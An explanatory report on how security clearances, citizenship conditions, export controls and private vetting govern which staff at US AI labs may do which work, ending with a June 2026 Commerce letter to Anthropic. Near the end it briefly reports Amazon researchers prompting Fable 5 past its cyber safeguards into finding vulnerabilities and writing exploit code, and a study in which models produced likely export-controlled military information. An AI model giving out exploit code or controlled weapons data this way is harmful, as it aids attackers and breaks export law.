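# Security clearance and citizenship requirements in AI lab workforces

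## The rules that sort AI lab staff by citizenship

Security clearance and citizenship requirements determine which employees of an American AI company may do which kinds of work. They most affect the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States these are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The labs recruit researchers from around the world, but they also sell to US defense and intelligence agencies, which with rare exceptions share secrets only with US citizens. Export law also restricts what some foreign employees may see, and the labs screen employees because they fear that a foreign government will steal their models.

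### Government customers, international staff

The agencies buy from the labs because they have nothing comparable of their own. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026 to speed up the agencies' use of AI. Nguyen, who earlier led AI adoption at the National Security Agency, argues that the government now depends on models it could not reproduce, and so has to manage the firms that own them. It can offer those firms large contracts, joint security research, shared threat intelligence, and help against rivals who copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs.

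The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two contract terms, which barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic has nevertheless continued to build up its classified business. Its 2026 advertisement for a security administrator, *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, describes the job as critical to the company's ability to support classified work. The successful applicant would be the team's second hire.

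Many of the best AI researchers come from abroad, and the labs compete for them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. That figure covers the field, not any particular lab, and it overstates the share whom a citizenship rule could exclude because it includes people who have since become US citizens.

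Anthropic treats its dependence on foreign staff as a business risk. Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reported that the company warned investors in its October 2026 securities filing that tighter immigration policy could make skilled people harder to recruit and keep. It added that the government might single out its employees' visas because of the company's public positions on AI regulation. The rules below concern what foreign employees may do once a visa allows them to work in the country.

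### Terms that sound alike

Classified information is information that the government restricts by law to approved people. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for companies that handle it. Information is graded by the harm that a leak could do. A leak of Confidential information could damage national security, and a leak of Secret information could seriously damage it. Top Secret is the level above Secret. Information becomes classified only when the government designates it so, regardless of its commercial value. A lab's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) may therefore be worth billions of dollars and still be unclassified.

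A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. To see specific information, the employee must also need it for the job and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The company needs its own facility clearance before it can take part in classified work.

A foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen. This includes lawful permanent residents, better known as green-card holders, even those who have lived in the country for decades. (The manual sets apart a small group of people, such as those born in American Samoa, who are US nationals without being citizens. They hardly figure in the debate about AI labs.)

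Export controls restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial and dual-use items, meaning those with both civil and military applications. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. Both can apply inside a US office, because showing controlled technology to certain foreign employees counts as exporting it. This is called a deemed export under the EAR.

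Export law classifies staff differently from the clearance rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) defines a US person as a citizen, a US national, a lawful permanent resident, a refugee or someone granted asylum. Any other individual is a foreign person, typically an engineer on a work visa in the case of an AI lab. The ITAR definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign person*, also excludes permanent residents from this category. A green-card holder is therefore both a foreign national and a US person.

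### Four requirements and where each comes from

A clearance requirement, an export restriction, a citizenship condition in a job advertisement, or the lab's own vetting can keep an employee away from a piece of work. People often confuse these, but they have different origins, and an employee can satisfy one and fail another.

When a lab signs a contract that involves Secret documents, everyone who will read them needs a clearance, but colleagues who work only on the commercial product do not. Executive Order 12968 (Federal Register, 1995) limits eligibility to US citizens whose history shows, among other things, loyalty, reliability and "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion." The order also prohibits discrimination by national origin, and a naturalization certificate proves citizenship as well as a birth certificate does. Foreign relatives can still affect the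 decision because a foreign government may be able to put pressure on them, and officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

Non-citizens have one narrow route to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which administers clearances for defense contractors, can issue a limited access authorization to a non-citizen with rare and urgently needed skills when no suitable citizen is readily available. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that this authorization is not a clearance. It allows access only up to the Secret level and ends with the project. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it also excludes intelligence information, so it is of little use to a lab whose classified customers are intelligence agencies.

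Export restrictions attach to the technology, so they can apply to a lab that has never sold anything to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), from the Commerce Department office that administers the EAR, treat a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Whether the lab needs a license depends on the technology and the country. The same release might require a license for a Chinese engineer but not for a British one. The rule does not apply to green-card holders or naturalized citizens, as the Bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs* explain.

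Such a restriction can take effect with little warning. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off access for its own foreign-person employees. The department's definition of a foreign person covered employees on work visas but not green-card holders. The department lifted the controls on June 30. They did not involve a contract or depend on security clearances.

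Hiring law limits when an employer may put a citizenship condition in a job advertisement. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* generally forbids employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green-card holders because of their citizenship status. (A green-card holder who becomes eligible for citizenship and does not apply within six months loses this protection.) The main exception applies when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the distinction. People on work visas have no protection against citizenship-status discrimination, although the law generally forbids employers from rejecting them because of their national origin.

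A 2026 advertisement for engineers to build government versions of Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, Public Sector*, shows how such a condition can stand apart from a clearance. Applicants must prove US citizenship. An active clearance appears only among the things that strong candidates may also have. Anthropic gives the customer as its reason: the job supports a federal, state or local government agency and is subject to citizenship-based restrictions. (The advertisement also carries the company's usual offer to sponsor visas, which is no help to anyone who could take this particular job.)

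Export law is a poor reason to limit a job to citizens, even if the work involves export-controlled technology. Neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains any hiring requirement, and green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum can see the technology without a license. The U.S. Department of Justice says its investigators have found employers who broke hiring law by limiting jobs to citizens because they misunderstood export law.

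Labs do their own vetting because they fear theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and an employee with the right access may be able to copy them. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from the US intelligence world to counter foreign spying. A lab can vet employees who will never handle classified documents or controlled technology, and it can vet native-born citizens as closely as anyone else. Passing this vetting does not give an employee a security clearance, and a lab does not have to trust someone with the weights because they hold one.

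How deep such checks should go is more a matter of opinion than of settled rules. A proposal published by Just Security would match the depth of each check to what the employee can access. Most staff would have their legal status checked and be screened against government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and financial ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most thorough review. The government may come to share this work, since NSPM-11 lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that agencies can offer AI companies. That would blur the line between a lab's private checks and the government's, but employees who passed would still not hold a security clearance as a result.

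### Four employees compared

The table shows how each requirement affects four hypothetical engineers at one lab, who are equally good at the job and all have permission to work in the United States. The export column assumes technology that the government controls for both India and China, and the vetting column follows the graduated approach just described.

| Employee | Clearance for classified work | Export-controlled technology | Job advertised for US citizens only | The lab's own vetting |
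|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizen | Eligible, subject to investigation | No license needed | Can apply | Depth depends on access |
| Naturalized citizen with family in China | Eligible, subject to investigation; family ties may weigh in the decision | No license needed | Can apply | Depth depends on access; family ties may bring more questions |
| Indian green-card holder | Not eligible; limited access to Secret material in rare cases | No license needed | Cannot take the job if a law or government contract requires citizenship; otherwise the condition is generally unlawful | Depth depends on access; foreign ties may bring more questions |
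| Chinese engineer on a work visa | Not eligible; limited access hardly conceivable | License needed; for military technology, the policy is to refuse it | Cannot take the job, and has no protection against citizenship-status discrimination | Depth depends on access; ties to China may bring more questions |

The green-card holder's results in the first two columns are opposite because permanent residence is enough under export law, while a clearance requires citizenship. She can read controlled source code that an Indian colleague on a work visa could see only under a license, but she cannot open a Secret document about how an agency uses the same software. A manager who describes her as "cleared" for export-controlled work is misusing the word and could mislead her about which projects she can join.

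The naturalized citizen has the same formal standing as the US-born citizen in every column, but their investigations may go differently, so the two can get different decisions for the same job. Relatives in China do not automatically disqualify him, but officials take them into account, and under the rule about resolving doubts, any doubts the officials cannot settle count against him.

The limits are tighter for the Chinese engineer, though he can still work at the lab. The EAR do not regulate hiring, and according to Just Security, most lab employees will never need to see or generate controlled information. But he could see almost no classified information, because even a limited access authorization covers only what the United States is willing to release to the holder's own country.

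A change of legal status can change which rules apply to a person. If the Chinese engineer obtains a green card, the deemed-export rule stops applying to him, so his employer no longer needs a license to show him technology under the EAR. If the Indian green-card holder becomes a citizen, an agency can consider her for a clearance. The lab's own vetting may not change in either case, since the person's relatives, travel and finances are the same as before.

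## How a company and its employees obtain clearances

A company must start the clearance process before its employees can, because the government investigates a contractor's employees only at the request of a company that has a facility clearance or is in the process of getting one.

### The facility clearance

A lab needs a sponsor to obtain a facility clearance and cannot apply for one itself. The sponsor can be an agency that wants the lab's help with classified work or a contractor that already holds a clearance. This requirement comes from the industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117 (see *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR). An agency can sponsor a lab before any contract is signed if the lab must read classified documents to prepare a bid. A lab with no prospect of classified work cannot get a clearance.

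To hold a facility clearance, a company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. Google DeepMind's London headquarters could not meet the location requirement, so Google needs a US entity to hold the clearance. A cleared lab needs separate government approval to keep classified documents in its offices. Without that approval, it must do its classified work elsewhere, such as at a government site.

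Three officials need clearances at the same level as the company's: the senior manager with final authority over the facility, the facility security officer who runs the security program, and the official responsible for insider threats. One person can hold more than one of these posts. These officials must be US citizens except in unusual cases, according to the eCFR's *Procedures*.

The rule is more flexible about other leaders. The company lists everyone who holds a majority stake or could influence its classified work, and DCSA either requires each person to hold a clearance or lets the company formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution affirming that the person will have no access to classified information and cannot harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A Canadian co-founder could stay on the board this way. A Canadian chief executive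 would be a harder case, because whoever has final authority over the facility needs a clearance. A lab might solve this by putting its classified work in a subsidiary with a cleared head. DCSA assesses parent and subsidiary separately, and a board can exclude a parent company by the same kind of resolution if DCSA accepts it.

### What foreign investors change

DCSA also reviews the company for foreign ownership, control or influence, which means checking whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or damage a classified contract. Under the eCFR text, a foreign government's power counts even if that government has never used it. The rule sets no percentage at which a foreign stake disqualifies a company. DCSA considers the size of the stake, the investor's country and its record of spying on US targets, whether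 that country's government owns or controls the investor, and the company's foreign loans and income. The company must disclose these foreign ties on a standard form, the SF 328, and state whether any of its directors or executives are non-citizens.

The review covers a company's owners and leaders. Employing foreign engineers does not in itself put the company under foreign influence, even if they make up most of its research staff.

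Several frontier labs have raised money abroad, some of it from foreign governments. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, and Anthropic's include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. These investments do not rule out a facility clearance. If a foreign investor has no right to a board seat and too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution may be enough. The board names the shareholder, describes the shares, and certifies every year that the investor is excluded from classified information. If the investor has a right to a board seat but no control, the company may have to sign a security control agreement and appoint a cleared US citizen as an outside director. The agreement does not limit the classified information the company can receive.

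The remedies are stricter if the foreign investor controls the company. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps minority representation on the board, but the government may have to find that giving the company Top Secret information is in the national interest before doing so. The owner can instead transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens through a voting trust or proxy agreement, which removes that requirement.

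The labs' best-known foreign backers hold minority stakes, so the lighter remedies are the most likely to matter. The government is likely to scrutinize a state-owned fund more closely than a private investor with the same number of shares. The question of foreign influence can also come up again, because a cleared company has to report significant changes, which might include a new funding round or a large foreign loan. If the company will not accept a remedy, the government invalidates its clearance. The company then cannot win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing ones only if the customer agrees.

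### The employee's clearance

A lab may request clearances only for people whose tasks on a classified contract require them. It must keep the number to a minimum, and the rule expressly forbids building a "cache of cleared employees." A lab therefore cannot clear its whole research staff in case some later become useful to a classified project.

The employee first shows the facility security officer original or certified proof of citizenship. She then fills in the SF-86, a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign travel, finances, drug use and any criminal record. She must also list the foreign nationals she is close to, which can take a while if she has spent years on international research teams. The security officer checks that the form is complete but may not share its contents within the company, even with her manager.

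Investigators automate record searches where possible and conduct interviews when needed. They investigate more deeply for Top Secret than for Secret, and some agencies add a polygraph. Government adjudicators then decide whether to grant the clearance. If they grant it, the employee signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness, and the lab can show her the classified information she needs for her part of the contract. Access to certain intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information, requires a further decision by the agency that controls it.

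A recruit who already holds a suitable clearance can usually skip a new investigation, because the government has to accept its earlier one unless it has new and serious doubts. This is why a lab might list an active clearance as an advantage even for a job that does not require one.

The checks continue after the decision. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) requires cleared staff to report foreign travel and contacts. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but it retired those reviews at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated record checks send alerts to security staff. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported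 that contractors account for roughly 984,000 enrollments. Industry representatives complained that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, and that the government has no deadline for resolving it. The government can also suspend or revoke a clearance, which gives it some leverage over cleared employees who criticize it.

### Foreign relatives, second passports and appeals

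Executive Order 12968 requires citizenship for a clearance but does not distinguish between citizens by how they acquired it. Differences between citizens arise at adjudication, when officials apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The directive sets out 13 guidelines on matters such as debt, drug use and the handling of protected information, and two of them directly concern people with ties abroad.

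The guideline on foreign influence concerns relatives, friends and property through which a foreign government could put pressure on the applicant. Officials consider how close the relationship is, what the relative does, which country is involved, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. A retired mother in Toronto will probably cause little trouble, but a brother who works at a Chinese state laboratory could lead to a denial, even if the applicant has done nothing wrong and would never knowingly help China.

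The guideline on foreign preference is about the applicant's own acts, such as taking a job that serves another government's interests over those of the United States. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone. Before the current directive took effect in 2017, applicants often had to give up a foreign passport. They can now keep one if they disclose it and use their US passport to enter and leave the country.

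An employee whom DCSA proposes to deny a clearance receives a written statement of reasons. She can reply, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and bring a lawyer at her own expense. If she loses, she can go to an appeal board. Since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally declined to review the security judgment itself. Someone who loses only a temporary clearance cannot appeal at all.

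It is hard to say how often foreign ties lead to a denial. The hearings office publishes its decisions without names, and money problems have long been the most common ground cited, ahead of foreign influence. But those decisions exclude people who gave up, or whose employers withdrew the request, before a hearing. The council's progress report gives figures for pending cases and processing times, but not for denials. So a lab cannot give a recruit with parents in Shanghai a reliable estimate of his chances of being cleared.

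### Limited access for non-citizens

Non-citizens can get only a limited access authorization, a narrow exception for people with rare skills. DCSA requires either an official decision that the information may be disclosed to the person or a State Department export license. The senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the application. The lab also needs an approved technology control plan, which is its written procedure for keeping controlled technology from staff who may not receive it. The employee then undergoes the investigation normally used for Top Secret, even though the authorization covers nothing above Secret. She cannot get temporary access while she waits. If she later sees classified material outside the approved program, DCSA treats it as a compromise of classified information.

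The rule describes suitable cases as rare, and the council's progress report gives no count of them. Besides intelligence information, the authorization excludes communications security information, which concerns the protection of government communications.

### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs reported average clearance times for contractor employees in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). A first Top Secret clearance took 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, when officials decide whether to grant the clearance. A first Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication, which was the longest stage in both cases.

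Older figures show shorter waits, but the government calculated them differently. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The newer averages include the slow cases, so the increase does not prove that the process has slowed. Figures for 2020 to 2024 are even less reliable, because agencies understated the time in much of the data they reported, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

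The table applies the latest averages to an engineer who accepts a lab's offer on January 4, 2027. It assumes the lab already holds a facility clearance, needs her for a classified contract, and starts the paperwork the same day.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Offer accepted and case started | January 4 | January 4 |
| Investigation begins | January 25 | January 24 |
| Adjudication begins | March 25 | May 1 |
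| Decision | July 20 | September 4 |

She could start her first classified task within days of the decision, after signing the nondisclosure agreement and attending a security briefing. Until then, the lab can employ her on unclassified work. Temporary eligibility could let her start months earlier, but officials may grant it only if they have found nothing that calls her eligibility into question. An engineer with close family in China cannot be sure of getting it, and may well wait longer than average for the final decision. If the contract involves sensitive compartmented information, the agency must also decide separately whether to give her access.

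The government is trying to shorten the wait with AI. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official describes using AI to make very small decisions and then pass the results to a human. Separately, 39 agencies, out of a target of 68, use a service that adjudicates simpler cases automatically. Labs may gain less from this than other employers, since a researcher with foreign relatives, co-authors and bank accounts is unlikely to count as a simple case.

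DCSA's backlog of investigations also rose from a low of about 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third fiscal quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Part of the increase came from continuous vetting, because investigators have to follow up on its alerts. The computer system meant to support the whole process is years late. The Defense Department originally expected to finish it in 2019, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026).

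Facility clearances may be speeding up more. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, to sponsor selected startups for facility clearances before they win a major contract and hold the clearances for them for more than a year. DCSA's chief operating officer said the agency was clearing such companies five to six times faster by handling the personnel and building requirements at the same time and using automation to sort cases. He did not say how many days the process takes. The program is for venture-backed and other small businesses. The largest labs need it less because agencies already want their models and can sponsor them directly.

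### The proposal for cryptography research

All of these rules apply to work for the government. On December 6, 2026, Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, was considering requiring clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research. The report, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, relied on two anonymous sources. They said the NSA also wanted to see significant code-breaking results first and to limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption.

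Recent AI results in cryptography had alarmed the NSA. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

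A clearance requirement for such research would be unusual because a clearance normally gives access to secrets that the government already controls. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A theorem that a lab's model proves on the lab's own computers does not obviously fit that description. The main exception is nuclear weapons, because Congress restricted information about their design by statute, no matter who produces it. Congress has passed no such law for cryptography.

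The clearance process described above would not fit a lab's own research either. Under the current rule, a lab can request a clearance only for someone whose work on a classified contract requires it, and the lab's own research involves no such contract. The NSA could solve this by signing contracts with the labs and classifying the results, or the labs could agree to use only cleared staff. Otherwise, the NSA would probably need new legal authority.

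Such a rule would also remove every non-citizen from the research, including green-card holders who can lawfully read export-controlled source code today. A limited access authorization would help little because it doesn't cover intelligence or communications security information. Citizens without a clearance might have to stop work for more than half a year.

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends a formal requirement, who would enforce it, or how widely it would apply. On December 8 the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

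OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that others in the industry and independent experts argue that controls on research would harm national security. The case for restriction is strongest while only a few US companies can do the work, because China could then steal a result it could not soon find for itself. The case weakens as other countries' models catch up, because restrictions would then leave those who defend encryption short of researchers while foreign code-breakers carried on. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

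In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference could break arms-export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own, and Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his group's work anyway. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders within months after public protests.

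The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication, and some did. The reported first-look proposal resembles that arrangement, although nobody in 1981 needed a clearance to do the research. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption software, but it had largely given up by the end of the decade. According to Reuters, a clearance requirement would be the strictest US restriction on cryptography since then. The NSA may succeed more easily now than in the 1970s, when it faced academics at many universities who wanted to publish. This time it has had to persuade only a few companies, which also want its contracts and its help against spies.

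## How export controls limit what foreign employees may see

Most research at a frontier lab involves no classified contract, so the clearance rules do not apply to it. Export controls can still restrict it, mainly through the deemed-export rule, under which a conversation with a foreign employee in a U.S. office may count as an export.

### How the deemed-export rule works

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which is one sentence of the EAR. The rule ties each release only to the country where the employee most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. To apply it, a lab has to answer four questions.

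1. Do the EAR cover the information? They leave out published information and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A lab can give any employee a paper from a public conference, however sensitive its subject.
2. Would the employee receive a release? A release occurs when someone inspects an item closely enough to learn the technology or source code, or learns it in conversation or in writing. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Neither is potential access, so an engineer who has permission to open a folder but never opens it has not received what is inside.
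3. Is the employee a foreign person? If she is a US person, the lab can stop here.
4. Does this technology need a license for the employee's country? The Commerce Department's control list gives each listed item a classification number, which determines the countries that require a license. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, as Just Security points out.

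The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public notice. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The ITAR apply the same idea more strictly to military technical data. A release counts as an export to every country where the employee has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. The lab also generally needs a license whatever the country, for a German engineer as well as an Indian one. The table shows how the two sets of rules treat four hypothetical employees.

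| Employee | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen on a work visa | India | India |
| Former Chinese citizen, now Canadian, on a work visa | Canada | Canada and China |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada, on a US work visa | Canada | Canada and China |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None; the rule does not apply | None; the rule does not apply |

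Under the EAR, the second employee's employer can treat her like any other Canadian. Under the ITAR she is also Chinese, and the State Department has a policy of denying licenses for China. That policy comes from the arms embargo the United States imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Showing military technical data to a Chinese national counts as exporting it to China, so the embargo covers even an engineer who has lived in San Francisco for ten years. A clean record does not help her much, because the policy applies to the country rather than the individual.

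The EAR have no such blanket policy for Chinese nationals. The Commerce Department considers applications one person at a time. Each application includes a resume, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. They can attach conditions to an approval.

A US green card exempts an employee from both sets of rules, but a pending application does not. Two colleagues from the same university in Beijing can have different access if one has her green card and the other is still waiting. The lab may still need a license to send the first colleague controlled files while she is abroad, because sending technology out of the country is an ordinary export regardless of who receives it.

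### Weights, code and access to a model

Model weights are the part of a lab's work that most clearly counts as technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself," and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release. A lab needs a license to show weights to foreign staff only if the government has listed the weights or written to the company, and the Commerce Department is not enforcing the one listing it created. Export law therefore generally allows a lab to let a Chinese engineer on a work visa handle raw weights today. Labs that restrict this access usually do so because they fear theft.

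The deemed-export rule explicitly covers source code, so showing code to a foreign employee can be a release, but only some code needs a license. Ordinary code for training a language model probably doesn't, since the control list mostly describes items by their technical function and has no general entry for such code. Code for a weapons program may need one, and a lab that designs its own chips should check whether that work does too.

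An employee who types questions into an unreleased model sends text to a server and gets text back, much as a customer does, without seeing the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions are still on the Bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably be unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

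The government could argue that access to a model amounts to a release if it lets a rival recover much of what the model can do. The best support for this argument is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the finished program, known as object code. It would be odd to treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release for a model but not for other software. As the law is written, letting a foreign employee use a model is therefore probably not an export in itself.

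### When a model's answer is controlled

Khawam and Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that some of the answers an employee gets from an AI model are already controlled technology. Both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by what it can be used for, so a description of a missile guidance system that would be technical data if an engineer wrote it is also technical data if a model generates it.

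To test whether models can produce such material, the Institute worked with an expert who used to analyze for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers direct questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as controlled in at least one category.

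This shows that the problem is real, but not how large it is. Nobody checked the answers by building anything from them, and a confident but wrong answer may not be controlled, because the EAR control information only if it is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. The Institute also withheld the categories it had tested to avoid publishing a guide to getting round the rules, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Models have improved since then, so a new test would probably find more.

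The harder legal question is whether the answers count as published information, which both sets of rules exclude. Models learn largely from public text, and Khawam and Schnabel accept that many answers just reproduce it. They give three reasons why the exclusion does not always apply. First, a model can combine scattered facts into something that appears in no single source. Second, some training data may not meet the legal definition of published, especially under the ITAR, which recognize only certain channels, such as bookstores and libraries. Third, an answer to one user is not a publication.

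The argument about combining facts is the strongest, since a worked-out design can be new even if every fact in it is public. The last argument is weaker, because a passage from a library book is still public after a model repeats it to one person. A lab therefore has to find out where each sensitive answer came from, which is difficult when the model gives no reliable record of its sources.

If a model's answer is export-controlled, Khawam and Schnabel think the most defensible view is that the company running the model is the exporter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent. A lab could break the law if a German engineer asked an internal model about radar and the answer was good enough to be controlled. Internal models are riskier than public ones because they may be more capable and may not yet have safeguards.

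Even so, the argument covers only particular answers and does not make the whole model off-limits to foreign staff. Harvard Law Review makes this point against the government, arguing that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it and noting that the Bureau has said potential access is not a release. A lab would be rash to ignore the risk in weapons-related work, where controlled answers are most likely, but the risk is slight for an engineer who uses the model to fix a billing page.

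### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI diffusion rule, which added the weights of the most powerful models to the control list as entry 4E091 and also limited exports of advanced chips. The threshold for weights was about 10^26 computing operations in training, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a seller of export-compliance software. The rule did not cover models whose developers publish their weights.

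Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration had "generally exempted most" of its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because of the likely effect on US business. He did not say whether the control on weights was among those exempted. Without an exemption, that control might be expected to affect the labs' own foreign staff first, since they are the foreign persons most likely to handle weights.

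The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown and McGuire say the government is not enforcing it. Either way, by the summer of 2025 labs had no enforced rule to follow when deciding who could see their weights. For the next year, the administration presented its light regulation as a success.

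### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend their systems, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

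Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the Treasury Secretary, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*.

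A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. It required a license to send either model abroad, transfer it between foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it had taken both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m., Fortune (2026) reported.

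The letter, known as an "is informed" letter, cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets the department require a license when an item might end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries.

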